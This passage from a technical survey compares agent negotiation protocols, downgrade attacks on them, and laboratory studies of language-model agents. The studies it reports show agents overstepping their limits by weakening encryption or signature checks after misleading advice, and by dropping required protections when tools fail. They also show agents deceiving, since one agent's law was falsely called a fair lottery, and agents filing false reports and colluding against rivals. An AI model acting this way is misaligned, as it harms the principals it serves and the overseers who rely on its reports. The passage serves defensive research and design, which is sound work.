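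Other obligations, such as logging and deletion, fit less well as preconditions. A precondition must hold before an agent uses a capability, but logging happens during the work and deletion comes after it. The data retention field covers deletion at the end of a session, but a supplier may need the drawings for weeks, and Somoza advises against sessions longer than seven days between organisations. The supplier would then have to choose "durable" and state its retention policy in the capability's definition. Both agents must point to the same definition, so they cannot negotiate the retention period, and they lose the capability if their definitions differ.

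The draft's general rule for numbers, that the lower one applies, would also weaken some obligations. Definitions can include new numerical conditions, and the rule is right for a ceiling such as requests per minute. But in the manufacturer's negotiation, it would set log retention at 30 days rather than 90. A definition would need its own rule for numbers where higher is stricter.

Conditions are also optional, and the draft does not specify what to do when only one manifest contains a particular condition. If the manufacturer limits its data to the EU and the supplier's manifest has no entry for regions, the safe result is to keep the limit. But a developer could read the rule as keeping only what appears in both manifests, which would remove the limit. Somoza specified the rules so that different programs would get identical results, but programs that read this rule differently would not.

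### Refusals override everything else

ATN excludes a capability from the agreement if either agent has refused it, by name or by category, whatever the other fields contain. An agent cannot trade away a refusal for a lower price or a shorter session. Refusals are therefore the strictest limit in ATN and should be the hardest for a persuasive counterpart to change, provided the software applies them before a language model can influence the outcome.

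The draft is less clear about which capabilities a refusal covers. Its proposed categories include financial transactions, personal data, weapons, medical advice and legal advice, but capabilities have no field that assigns them to a category, so developers have to decide where each one belongs. Starting a payment is clearly a financial transaction, but whether reading a customer database counts as processing personal data depends on the database. In the sample manifest, the agent refuses to write data to external systems. The combination rule ignores the limit to external systems, so a program that followed it exactly would have to drop writing altogether.

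### Protecting the choice of version

The draft uses the term "downgrade attack" only for the choice of ATN version. The initiator sends a list $V$ of the versions it supports. The responder receives a list $V'$, which should be the same, picks the highest version on $V'$ that it also supports, and includes $V'$ in the offer it signs. If an on-path attacker has removed an entry,

$$V' \neq V,$$

and the initiator can see the difference, because the responder has signed a list that the initiator never sent. The attacker cannot correct the list without forging the responder's signature. If the agents have no version in common, the responder must reject the handshake.

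In TLS 1.3, the server's signature covers the whole handshake up to that point, but ATN's responder signs only the version list and random number that the initiator sent. The initiator's request relies on the initiator's own signature and the encrypted connection for protection. The draft requires the responder to return the version list but does not explicitly require the initiator to compare it with the original and stop if they differ. An implementation that omitted this comparison would be open to downgrade attacks even though the responder signs the list.

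ATN has only one version so far, which leaves an attacker no older one to choose. The check will matter if a second version appears and operators keep the first for compatibility. Somoza expects a later version to prefer signatures that withstand quantum computers. If an agent still accepted the old signatures once attackers could forge them, it would also lose the protection of the signed list.

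### Evidence of a broken agreement

Somoza acknowledges that ATN cannot stop an agent from making a financial transaction after signing a refusal to do so. The protocol supplies evidence to make violations "expensive and discoverable, not impossible". Contracts and laws have to define what is allowed, and someone has to impose a penalty. For high-stakes uses such as payments, clinical decisions and control of machinery, the draft requires operators to add software or hardware that blocks forbidden actions as they happen, for example a proxy that checks every outgoing call against the agreed terms.

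Such a proxy normally runs on the side of the agent it restrains. The manufacturer can use one to stop its own agent from sending the wrong drawings, but it has to take the supplier's word that the supplier has one too.

The draft goes too far when it compares ATN with certificate transparency, the public logs that let browser makers detect wrongly issued web certificates, and suggests that ATN likewise makes undetected misbehaviour infeasible. A wrongly issued certificate is useful only when shown to a browser, where someone can notice it, but a supplier can keep a copy of a drawing on its own server for years without anyone outside seeing it. The receipt would prove only that the supplier made the promise, and the draft itself notes that separate evidence of the violation is also needed.

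A receipt is more useful in a dispute over what the parties agreed. It fixes the final terms and identifies the exact manifests used to calculate them, so an investigator with copies of the manifests can repeat the calculation. It omits the initiator's original request and any counter-offers. To find out whether an agent gave up a requirement during the handshake, the investigator would need the full transcript, which the draft does not require either side to keep. Publishing receipts in a public log is also optional, though Somoza recommends it for high-value sessions.

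Somoza estimates that the handshake takes 500 to 1,500 milliseconds on first contact and 150 to 300 between agents that have already stored each other's documents, with no delay for later requests in the same session. These are planning figures rather than measurements, and the steps listed for a first contact add up to about 320 to 660 milliseconds. Either delay is small for agents that spend several seconds on each step of a task.

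Somoza has written a prototype but says it is not ready for production and has not been audited for security. In a test between two artificial agents with different limits, it produced a signed receipt whose terms matched the rules. Somoza's account of the test mentions lower numbers, intersected lists and refusals, but not merged preconditions. The prototype has placeholders for finding agents through their websites and for publishing receipts.

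In the draft, Somoza thanks reviewers Ben Schwartz and Aijun Wang, whose comments on the first version led to substantial changes. The revised version moved the descriptions of agents from DNS to ordinary web pages. The changes Somoza credits to the reviewers all concern how agents find each other's documents, not how agents combine terms.

### Local policy and later changes

*Requirements for Agent Session Establishment, Capability Negotiation, and Sessionless Interaction* (Feng, 2026) lists eleven requirements for any protocol of this kind and leaves the messages and formats to others. Feng wrote the document, dated 20 August, as a contribution to the IETF's working group on agent protocols, but it too is an individual draft.

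In Feng's model, two agents first authenticate each other, then negotiate capabilities, then agree on the details of the session. At every stage, each agent applies its own policy and may accept, decline or propose an alternative. If they cannot agree on authentication, capabilities or conditions, they must not start a session. Services that help agents find or reach each other may not make these choices for them unless the agents have explicitly authorised it.

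In effect, these rules enforce a minimum that each principal sets for itself. Feng mentions attackers who remove a form of authentication from a list or add a weaker one, and requires each side to check the result against its own policy to counter them. The negotiation of capabilities must also be protected against tampering. However, the rules do not require the agents to reach the best terms they both support. Two agents can comply even if they settle on a weak option that both policies allow, or retry on weaker terms after a failure. A principal with a permissive policy therefore gets little protection except against tampering.

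ATN and Feng's model differ most in what an agreement allows. In ATN, the agents can start using the agreed capabilities once they have signed the receipt. In Feng's model, a new session only lets an agent ask for authorisation, and the other side then grants, limits or refuses each operation or type of operation. The manufacturer and supplier may agree that the supplier's agent can handle orders, but that agreement doesn't authorise any order. If a principal's policy requires human approval, nobody may tell the human approver that opening the session already counted as approval. Separate authorisation adds work for every operation, but it limits the damage from a bad handshake.

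Feng also covers changes during a session, such as when an agent gains or loses a capability, a principal withdraws an authorisation, or a connection breaks and resumes. None of these events may silently broaden an agent's authority or drop an existing constraint. A new capability counts only after both sides have accepted it, while a lost one must become unavailable at once. The Terrapin attack on SSH showed why protection has to continue after the handshake.

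The Agent Alignment Protocol treats delegation similarly. If the supplier's agent passes work to a subcontractor's agent, the subcontractor does not join the session or inherit its authority, and the supplier remains responsible for the constraints it accepted. ATN leaves more to the parties, who can set each capability to forbid calls to other agents, require a new handshake with each one, or let them work under the existing terms.

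Feng's rules forbid only silent concessions, so an agent may give up a constraint openly if its local policy permits this, and a language model that applies the policy may be open to persuasion. PAP, another proposal, published as an IETF Internet-Draft in June 2026, removes language models from such decisions. Its six-phase handshake between agents works without a language model. A model may help interpret what a user wants or present results, but it must not issue mandates, authorise the disclosure of data or sign receipts. This restriction would protect a floor from a persuasive counterpart, but it would also limit the handshake to terms that ordinary software can compare.

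An agent can refuse a session more easily when it has other agents to choose from. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer procedure of ten steps. An agent searches a directory, ranks the candidates by capability, credentials, reputation, cost and risk, and opens secure sessions with several of them. It then picks one and rejects the rest, and the chosen agent signs a binding commitment before the work starts. Afterwards the requesting agent judges the result and either confirms or cancels, and the participants update the provider's reputation. A manufacturer with three suppliers to choose from can set a higher minimum standard than one with a single supplier. The reputation record also gives suppliers a reason to keep their promises, at least where the manufacturer can inspect the results.

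### Comparing values in the Agent Alignment Protocol

Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN) covers actions, limits and costs, while Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* also includes a declaration of values. AAP has three parts: a card on which an agent's operator declares its values and limits, a log of the agent's decisions, and a compatibility check between two cards.

Mnemom's sample card describes a shopping agent. The card lists three values (benefit to the principal, transparency and minimal use of data) and identifies deceptive marketing and hidden fees as conflicting with them. The agent may search, compare and recommend. It must refer any purchase above 100 to its principal, and it may not share passwords or sign up for services. The card also includes a commitment to keep the decision log for 90 days and make it available for questions. Several of these entries are permissions and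 obligations in the ordinary sense, so the card partly overlaps with an ATN manifest.

Before two agents cooperate, the software compares their cards to check whether they are compatible for the task. It returns a verdict, a score and a list of conflicts. If there is a conflict, Mnemom suggests referring it to the principals or negotiating a narrower task. *Show HN*, the Hacker News post that announced the project, gives the example of an agent that values "move fast" and another that values "rollback safety", the ability to undo a change. The pair gets a low score, and their operators learn of the disagreement before the agents start work on the same computer system.

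Mnemom's introduction to the software gives no formula for this score. It does explain a different score, from 0 to 1, which measures how closely an agent's logged decisions resemble its own card, not whether two agents are compatible. The software issues a warning if a decision passes the other checks but scores below 0.50.

The compatibility check also does not produce shared terms. If one card requires human approval for purchases above 100 and the other for purchases above 500, agents using ATN would look for terms that satisfy both. AAP's result has no field for such terms, so the agents need another way to decide which limit applies.

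Mnemom warns that the check covers only the values an agent declares and does not establish that the agent holds those values or will act on them. It calls AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol" and notes that an agent can produce a perfect log while working against its principal. *Agent Alignment Protocol*, the page for the later release 0.4.0, repeats these warnings.

The warnings are accurate, and the history of P3P suggests how much they could matter. Site owners had a reason to send whatever codes Internet Explorer accepted. If agents start to turn away partners with low compatibility scores, operators will have the same reason to declare whatever values score well. Leaving out conflicting practices could also help operators, as it helped site owners under P3P, because the software would have fewer conflicts to detect. The check can still reveal real differences in priorities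 between honest operators.

The decision log offers some check on the card. The software can compare the two to test whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions, avoided the forbidden ones and referred decisions to a person when the card required it. However, the agent's own software produces the log and records only selected decisions, so a partner that receives only the log sees just what the other side chose to record.

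The comparison also depends heavily on names. A card can list a permitted action with a description, such as "cron: manage scheduled patrol jobs", where cron is a program that runs tasks at set times. A person reading the card would take the description as a limit, but the software matches only the word before the colon, so a log entry for any cron task passes. ATN's hashed definitions are stricter, because two capabilities match only if their names and full definitions are both the same.

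Mnemom also offers a companion protocol, AIP, that monitors an agent's reasoning between turns and flags departures from the card before the agent acts. This could help an operator catch problems in its own agent that the log misses. It helps less against a dishonest partner, because the other company would have to let outsiders inspect its agent's reasoning.

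## Agora, ANP and AP2: published findings on agents accepting weaker protection

Agent Trust Negotiation gives two agents a fixed set of fields to compare. Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) instead let agents work out in natural language how they will communicate. This suits agents whose owners never planned for them to meet, but it makes the strongest common terms harder to define. Researchers have analysed both designs, along with A2A and Google's payments protocol AP2, mostly by studying the protocols' specifications. Others have tested in the laboratory whether agents weaken their own protection after reading bad advice or when a tool fails.

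### Choosing a protocol in natural language

Agora's designers wanted agents to handle many kinds of message at low cost and with little programming. These aims conflict. A language model can interpret almost any message, but running it every time is slow and expensive. Processing a fixed format takes little computing, but a programmer normally has to set the format up. In Agora, the agents set it up themselves. If the manufacturer's agent expects to send the supplier many orders, the two agents can agree on what an order should contain and record it in a Protocol Document, which their later messages follow. Each document has its own identifier, and agents can share documents without a central registry, so two agents with no prior contact can adopt one that others wrote.

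ANP has three layers and includes a similar negotiation. In the lowest layer, agents encrypt their messages and identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard for names whose owners can prove control with cryptographic keys. In the middle layer, they negotiate which protocol to use, and they could choose Agora. In the top layer, they find other agents, describe their abilities and carry out tasks.

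*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares Agora and ANP with MCP and A2A. It scores twelve possible weaknesses in each protocol, two of which directly concern downgrades.

| Protocol | Protection of what agents advertise or negotiate | Protection against a return to older versions |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | An attacker can change negotiation details undetected | Agents may accept older Protocol Documents |
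| ANP | Most implementations support checks, but these are manual and incomplete | The protocol gives version hints, but enforcement is optional |
| A2A | Depends on the deployment, because signing is optional | The protocol stays compatible with older versions |
| MCP | Operators can add components without verifying them | The protocol requires neither fixed versions nor signatures |

In Agora, agents can refer to a Protocol Document by its hash. A matching hash shows that both agents have the same text, but not that the text is the newest or safest available. An attacker who can alter the negotiation could therefore steer both agents to a genuine but outdated document, much as an attacker could give a WS-Policy client an old policy with a valid signature. Anbiaee and colleagues also found that Agora does not check signatures on these documents from end to end, so a forged update could spread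 from agent to agent.

The researchers scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3, multiplied the two, and called a result of 6 or 9 high risk. They rated MCP and Agora high-risk overall, both during operation and during updates, and considered ANP safer in several respects because of its cryptographic identities. These ratings are their own judgement, based on the protocols' designs. They had no record of incidents, and their only experiment concerned how MCP software chooses between tools with the same name.

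None of the twelve weaknesses covers an agent that argues for weaker terms, the danger Wibowo and Polyzos described for ANP. The closest is the lack of a baseline security policy. For Agora, Anbiaee and colleagues expected unclear policies to cause mostly compatibility errors. That seems to understate the risk for agents negotiating rules of conduct, because an agent without a minimum standard has no reason to refuse a weak document that the other side proposes. ANP's identities would not help either, because they only prove who made a proposal.

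The study also warns that downgrades become more likely when one system combines several protocols, because the protocols make different assumptions about identity and trust. Zheng and Zhang modeled such combinations formally and found a related problem that analyzing either protocol alone would have missed. When a shared bridge connected MCP to A2A, an attack on the MCP side could widen the authority that an agent delegated through A2A.

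### AP2: choosing the version before anyone signs

AP2 lets a shopping agent pay for goods on a user's behalf. Its main safeguard is the mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. Google published the first version in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away and defences against attackers who reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction.

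*Beyond the Mandate*, an analysis of version 0.2 from August 2026, describes how an attacker could remove those defences before the parties create any mandate. When the shopping agent looks up the merchant, it receives an agent card listing the AP2 version the merchant supports and the address to contact. An attacker who can interfere with this lookup can substitute a card that leads to a service supporting only version 0.1. The agent may accept the substitute if it checks the version identifier loosely and the card has no valid signature.

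The agent and the service then follow version 0.1 correctly. Every later signature is valid because they cover the purchase and not the lookup that determined the version. Neither the shopper nor the merchant sees any sign of a downgrade.

The researchers recommend that the agent compare the identifier exactly with a stored value or rely on a signed agent card. If the identifier does not match, the agent should abandon the purchase instead of falling back to the older version. The comparison works even at first contact because AP2's identifier is the same for every merchant. A signed card adds evidence that the address belongs to the right merchant, which the comparison cannot provide. An agent that refuses the older version will also refuse honest merchants who have not upgraded.

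More generally, the researchers advise designers to tie the signed document to the events that led up to the signature. To guard against a version downgrade, the parties would also authenticate the lookup and the choice of version, much as TLS 1.3 signs its handshake transcript.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on a test system they built, because AP2 had no complete public deployment. They did not measure what would happen in the card networks behind it. They rated the downgrade among the eight most serious of 48 threats. One person assigned the scores, and eight other experts then scored a sample of 25 threats, reaching the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement shows that people could apply the scoring rules consistently, but not that the attack is likely.

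The researchers built a scanner and ran it five times on a test system with planted flaws, including this weakness. The scanner's ordinary check of code and settings found the weakness in all five runs, while a part that used GPT-5.5 to simulate attacks found it in two.

### Dishonest participants in AP2

The downgrade needs an attacker who can interfere with the lookup, but two other demonstrations in *Beyond the Mandate* involve a dishonest participant. In one, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than 50 dollars. The merchant supplies product information and a quote that appear to justify a higher limit. Part of the agent is supposed to flag any departure from the user's request, but a change to its instructions has made it more lenient. The user then approves a request for 80 dollars of "headroom" that doesn't restrict who may receive the money, and the merchant charges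 the full amount.

The signed mandate in this case accurately records a permission that is too broad. To prevent this, the researchers would move the rule about departures out of the language model and into ordinary software. A merchant could still report a higher price, but could not raise the user's limit by giving an explanation. The approval screen would also have to show the exact maximum and clearly indicate when the payee was unrestricted.

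In the other case, a fraudster controls the shopping agent. Google's reference software lets the agent attach information about a payment's risk, including whether the customer has completed an extra identity check. Nobody verifies where this information came from, so the fraudster's agent can falsely report a low risk and a completed check, and the payment companies skip the check that might have exposed a stolen card. The researchers recommend accepting such information only inside a signed mandate, or as a signed statement from a source authorised to provide it.

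### What the A2A analysis did and did not cover

AP2's agents find each other through A2A. *A2ABreak*, published in September 2026, lists eleven weaknesses in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, none of which is a downgrade of a version or extension. This does not show that A2A is safe from downgrades, because the analysis did not consider attackers on the network and assumed that every party had turned on optional protections such as signed agent cards. The attack on AP2, by contrast, uses an outsider and an unverified card.

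The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the model for weaknesses. Sixteen candidate weaknesses passed an automated check. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed eleven, rejected four and found one duplicate. They did not attack deployed agents.

The closest finding concerns the skills that agents advertise. A signed card proves who published it, but not that the agent can do what the card lists. A dishonest agent can claim a skill it lacks, receive confidential data for a task, and return invented results without breaking any A2A rule. The proposed remedy is a signed statement from a third party that the client must check before delegating a sensitive task. The statement's reliability would depend largely on the third party's own checks, as with the privacy seals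 on P3P websites.

### Agents that weaken their own settings

Agents can also weaken protection themselves. In *Nothing Breaks* (September 2026), the GPT-5.1 agent removed a server's hybrid key exchange in all 40 undefended runs after reading a document that recommended an older encryption method. The researchers counted a downgrade only if the resulting settings were valid and no longer included the hybrid method. A program checked the settings, so the result did not depend on the agent's account of its work.

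In the control condition, GPT-5.1 read a neutral document of the same length and style and never removed the hybrid method. These runs used a simulated settings file. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with a real file and with other models.

| Model and test | Defence | Downgrades after the recommendation | Downgrades after the neutral document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simulated file | None | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
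| GPT-5.1, simulated file | Attack detector | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, simulated file | Written policy | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, real file | None | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1, real file | Attack detector | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1, real file | Written policy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack detector | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

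The detector looks for text that resembles an attempt to take over an agent, and the recommendation read like normal engineering advice. GPT-5.1 refused an obvious form of the same request in all 20 runs. Another defence, which separated instructions from retrieved data, prevented the downgrade in all 40 runs. A weaker version that only marked the retrieved text prevented it in 15 of 40.

The written policy, a list of forbidden changes added to the agent's instructions, stopped all five listed ways of weakening the key exchange in 200 runs without preventing legitimate edits. However, the list did not include extending the lifetime of keys, and the agent made that change in 23 of 40 runs. A principal who writes a minimum standard as a list of forbidden changes has the same problem whenever the agent encounters a weakening change that is not on the list.

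Claude Sonnet 5 did not show the same resistance in another test, where agents maintained a script that was supposed to install only software with a valid signature. After reading misleading advice, the model changed the script in all 20 runs so that it also installed software that should have failed the check. The checking command was still in the script each time, so searching for it by name would not have revealed the change. A phrase-matching program found that 18 of the model's 20 reports mentioned the security consequence.

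Agents sometimes weakened encryption without any misleading advice. GPT-5.1 did so in 5 of 180 runs with ordinary maintenance requests. The rate was higher, at 46 of 360, in a separate test of six models where the requested change was in the same file as the encryption settings. The researchers suspect that agents that rewrite a whole file are more likely to alter a nearby setting.

These laboratory results do not show how often agents weaken encryption in practice. The researchers searched a public collection of 33,580 code changes proposed by agents and found none that touched a post-quantum setting, but the collection did not include the relevant kind of server file. They also cite a real software defect that had a similar effect without involving an agent or an attacker. In some versions of OpenSSL released before a 2026 fix, a server configured to use a hybrid method could settle on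 a conventional one even when the client supported both.

### Why one test client is not enough

Removing the hybrid method causes no visible fault. The server starts, clients connect, and ordinary tests pass. *Nothing Breaks* argues that, for SSH, an operator can't reliably detect the change by connecting with any single test client and checking which method it gets.

The researchers examined thirteen SSH clients and found two families of quantum-resistant methods, one based on ML-KEM and the other on NTRU Prime. Some clients supported only one family. The researchers then set up a server that offered both families and removed each in turn.

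| Server offers | OpenSSH 9.6 gets | Go's SSH library gets | OpenSSH 10.5 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both families | NTRU Prime | ML-KEM | ML-KEM |
| NTRU Prime only | NTRU Prime | Conventional | NTRU Prime |
| ML-KEM only | Conventional | ML-KEM | ML-KEM |

A test client can detect the loss of ML-KEM only if it has used ML-KEM before and cannot fall back on NTRU Prime, and it can detect the loss of NTRU Prime only if it cannot fall back on ML-KEM, so no client can detect both. The newest client in the table supports both families and detects neither loss, although an operator might well choose it because it is the most capable. A client that ranks a conventional method between the two families still detects only the loss of the family it prefers.

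Two clients, one from each group, would detect both changes in this example. They might still miss other downgrades, because clients with identical abilities can get different results. In a TLS test, one such client kept its protection and another lost it after the server's operator moved the hybrid method one place down the list. The proof that no single client is enough covers only SSH with these two families, not TLS.

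The researchers built a tool that starts the server with the old settings and then the new ones, connecting to it with several clients each time. It reports a problem if any client loses the quantum-resistant encryption it had under the old settings. On eighteen constructed cases, its results matched those of the original experiments, and a typical check took 5.4 seconds. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers found only 30 usable real changes to test it on, below the minimum of 100 they had set in advance.

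This check tests the result of a change instead of searching for forbidden text, so it does not depend on predicting how an agent will make the change. The operator still has to decide which clients matter. A supplier's rules of conduct may likewise differ between customers, and one customer's agent sees only that customer's version.

### Dropping protection after a failure

An attacker may not need to give an agent any advice. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (November 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested what agents do when a protective step fails. For example, an agent might have to scan a report for confidential information and confirm its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent could wait, use another scanner, or upload the report without a scan, which completes the user's task but leaves an obligation unmet.

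An attacker who can make the scanner fail does not need to change the agent's instructions or send it a message. This resembles POODLE, where the attacker caused failures until a browser fell back to an older protocol. A browser had a short list of versions to try, but an agent can invent a new way to finish the task, so its operator cannot solve the problem by removing the weakest option from a list.

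Ma and colleagues tested seven language models on twelve kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. They ran 756 trials in a working test environment and caused failures either in targeted protective steps or at random. Among runs that ended normally, agents went on to drop a required protection in 41 of the 249 with targeted failures (16.5%) and 9 of the 247 with random ones (3.6%). Agents still completed the requested task in 39 of these 50 cases, so checking only for task completion would have missed those 39.

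Agents did not always stop when told that a check had failed. In 68 runs of a further experiment, an agent received genuine evidence that the protection was missing but still planned to continue without it. An error message gives the agent the right information, but the same language model that is working to finish the task still decides whether to continue.

Their defence, ARGUS, takes that decision away from the model. It keeps a list of obligations from a trusted source and records evidence that the agent has met them. Each piece of evidence applies to a particular file, authorisation and state of the system. For example, if the agent changes a file after scanning it, the old scan no longer counts.

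When a step fails, the agent may propose another way to do the task, using different tools if necessary, and ARGUS tests the new plan in isolation. For example, if a backup service fails, the agent can copy the file with another program, as long as it does so before changing the file, because a later copy would not preserve the original. ARGUS then checks the conditions again immediately before each sensitive operation, because a principal may have withdrawn an authorisation since the plan was approved.

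The researchers evaluated ARGUS in 864 further runs. Agents caused 97 violations in the runs without it and none in the 576 runs with enforcement. In half of those 576 runs, ARGUS only blocked unsafe operations, while in the other half it also helped the agent find a safe alternative. When services failed, this help raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed with protection intact by 22.2 percentage points, but the benefit varied between models. In a separate set of 448 scripted cases, which included payments, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority.

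These results support Feng's proposed rule that a change during a session must not silently remove a constraint. They also show why an agent needs something outside the language model to enforce that rule. But ARGUS can protect only obligations that someone has defined in advance, and only if every sensitive operation passes through its checks. Like ATN's preconditions, it works better for obligations that an agent must meet before acting than for promises about what happens afterwards, such as deleting drawings.

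## Language-model agents that write, vote on and enforce their own rules

ARGUS depends on people to define the obligations, but in several recent experiments, language-model agents wrote the rules, voted on them, or punished one another for breaking them. Most of these experiments had no attacker, so they show how agents agree on shared terms without interference, which is the baseline for judging any downgrade.

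### Norm negotiation before language models

Research on software that negotiates norms is older than language models. Boella and van der Torre, in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, a manuscript dated May 2006, divided the process into three steps. The agents first negotiate a shared goal that merges their separate desires. They then negotiate a norm for reaching that goal, which consists of obligations for each agent and sanctions or rewards. Finally, they accept the norm if they can expect one another to follow it and following it gives them what they originally wanted.

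The agents take turns proposing a norm, which the others accept or reject in order. A proposal succeeds only if everyone accepts it, and an agent whose turn it is to propose may end the negotiation instead. In one example, three agents have to divide five tasks. The first offers to do one task and assigns one to the second and three to the third. The third refuses. The second then offers to do two, leaving one for the first and two for the third, and all of them accept.

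Since each agent has a veto, none can be bound to terms below its floor without its consent. The model has no outside attacker. It also derives the permitted proposals from the agents' actual desires, so it does not cover an agent that lies about what it wants. It does allow for agents that break a norm after accepting it, so each norm comes with sanctions.

In 2021 Reyhan Aydoğan and colleagues tested norm negotiation with people, who bargained over a set of norms with a software agent.

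### Five agents that make laws for a fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, published in September 2026, Rehm replaced the veto with a majority vote. Five agents fish in a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round, and it starves and leaves the game if its catch and savings fall short. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

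After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move fish between them and a common treasury, or remove a member. The game's software tests each proposal on a copy of the current state and returns faulty ones to the agents that proposed them for correction. The agents then vote on the rest, using a one-sentence summary of each and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round, so the group does not have to rely on its members' promises.

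Rehm used eight models from four companies and ran each version of the game five times per model, or 40 runs per version. The table shows how often a group reached the last round without anyone starving. Members removed by law do not count as starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just sufficient | Falls to 32.5, but averages 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
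| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the abundant lake was nine more successful runs out of 40. Taken alone, it is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it was one of six comparisons between games with and without laws. Correcting for all six raises the p-value to 0.211, so chance could explain the improvement. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

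Across the three lakes, the agents enacted 531 of 2,171 proposals. They passed 35% of the proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of the laws that would immediately remove a named member, although such laws made up 17% of all proposals. The smallest lake could support four agents but not five, so this reluctance could doom the whole group there.

Two changes each raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the models reasoned at length before acting, they passed more laws of every kind, and all eleven successful groups had removed members. When the treasury began with 100 fish, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15.0%, but the improvement was not significant.

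In the smallest lake under the ordinary rules, only one of the enacted laws that named their victims removed more than one member. It passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including its author. The author had described the selection as a fair lottery, but the program chose by length of membership. The voters saw a summary and the names of those who would be removed, but not the program, so they could not check how the names were chosen.

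### How the ballot changed the vote

Some removal laws took effect only under a condition, such as a very low fish stock. If the condition was not yet met, the list of immediate effects included no removal. Agents passed 7.1% of these laws, more than four times the rate for laws with a named victim. Since the two groups of laws also differed in other ways, Rehm ran a controlled test.

For the test, Rehm took a law from one of the games. It suspended any agent that couldn't feed itself once the stock fell to a set level. In one version, the stock was already below that level, so the law would suspend an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. In another, the level was so low that the law would suspend agents only in a future crisis. The models approved the immediate suspension on 8.3% of ballots and the deferred one on 54.7%.

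The headline difference is easy to misread as an effect of wording alone. Deferral changes the terms as well, because the crisis may never come. Agents enacted 66 deferred removal laws during the games, and in only 24 cases did the group go on to remove anyone. A voter could therefore reasonably prefer a deferred removal to a certain one. A follow-up test separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim:

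| Timing of the removal | Ballot names the agent | Ballot does not name the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Deferred | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Within each row, the law is the same and only the ballot differs. Naming the agent reduced support for the deferred law by 22 percentage points, mostly because agents voted less often for their own removal. Support fell from 54% to 15% when the voter was the one at risk, but only from 56% to 51% when another agent was. The voters could have worked out who was at risk even without the name, because every ballot included figures showing which agent had caught too little.

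Showing the voters the whole program instead of a summary reduced support for the deferred removal from 74% to 35%. Two-thirds of the agents that saw the summary mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most of them had noticed it. Support for a harmless version of the law, which raised the agent's catch limit instead of removing it, also fell from 81% to 45%. Seeing the code seems to have made the agents more cautious about the law in general.

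The way the terms are described, even accurately, can thus change what the parties agree to. This matters for agents that negotiate rules of conduct, because many clauses have no effect on the day the parties agree. If a clause lets a supplier stop logging whenever storage runs short, a preview of the agreement's immediate effects would not show any loss of logging. Rehm points out that software can run a law written as code against a hypothetical state. The same method could show the manufacturer what the clause would do when its condition is met.

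The agents' votes also depended on short notes added to their instructions. In the smallest lake, they approved their own removal on 91% of ballots after a note about duty to the community and on 2.5% after a note about self-interest. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised a reward, so its effect can't be attributed to attitude alone. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when agents were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, and by 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would not survive. Agents this sensitive to their instructions cannot be relied on to uphold a minimum standard by themselves.

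None of these results came from a downgrade attack. Rehm varied the ballots to study voting but kept them accurate, and nobody interfered to get weaker terms. Removing a member was also not clearly a weaker outcome, since in the smallest lake it could save the other members.

Two exploratory tests, which Rehm kept out of the main conclusions, more closely resembled an attack. In one, threats and rewards for silence did not clearly change how four models voted. In the other, Rehm ran an automated search for a misleading message that would reliably change the vote of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

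### Enforcement when some agents report falsely

The fishery's software could carry out its laws directly, but a rule against deceptive advertising works only if somebody notices violations and acts on them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when agents can report one another. They gave the agents fixed rules and varied only the method of enforcement.

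The study, published in July, used three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. In the second, chatbots competed to give the answers users preferred. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake. Half the agents in each group were meant to follow the rules and half were misaligned.

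The researchers made some agents misaligned by training them on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. They made others misaligned by instructing them to win at any cost, in some cases with hints or direct instructions to misuse reports. Under the simplest form of enforcement, any report removed the accused agent from the competition.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code began to file false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had told them to. As a result, enforcement removed rule-following agents nearly as fast as violators. In rare cases, misaligned agents also tried to collude by recruiting others to file reports. In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. The researchers suggest that these reports were also self-interested, because removing an agent that overfishes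 leaves more fish for the others.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. The table shows each method's score for the agents that became misaligned through training. A score of 1 means the method was no better than chance at removing violators rather than rule-following agents, and higher scores are better.

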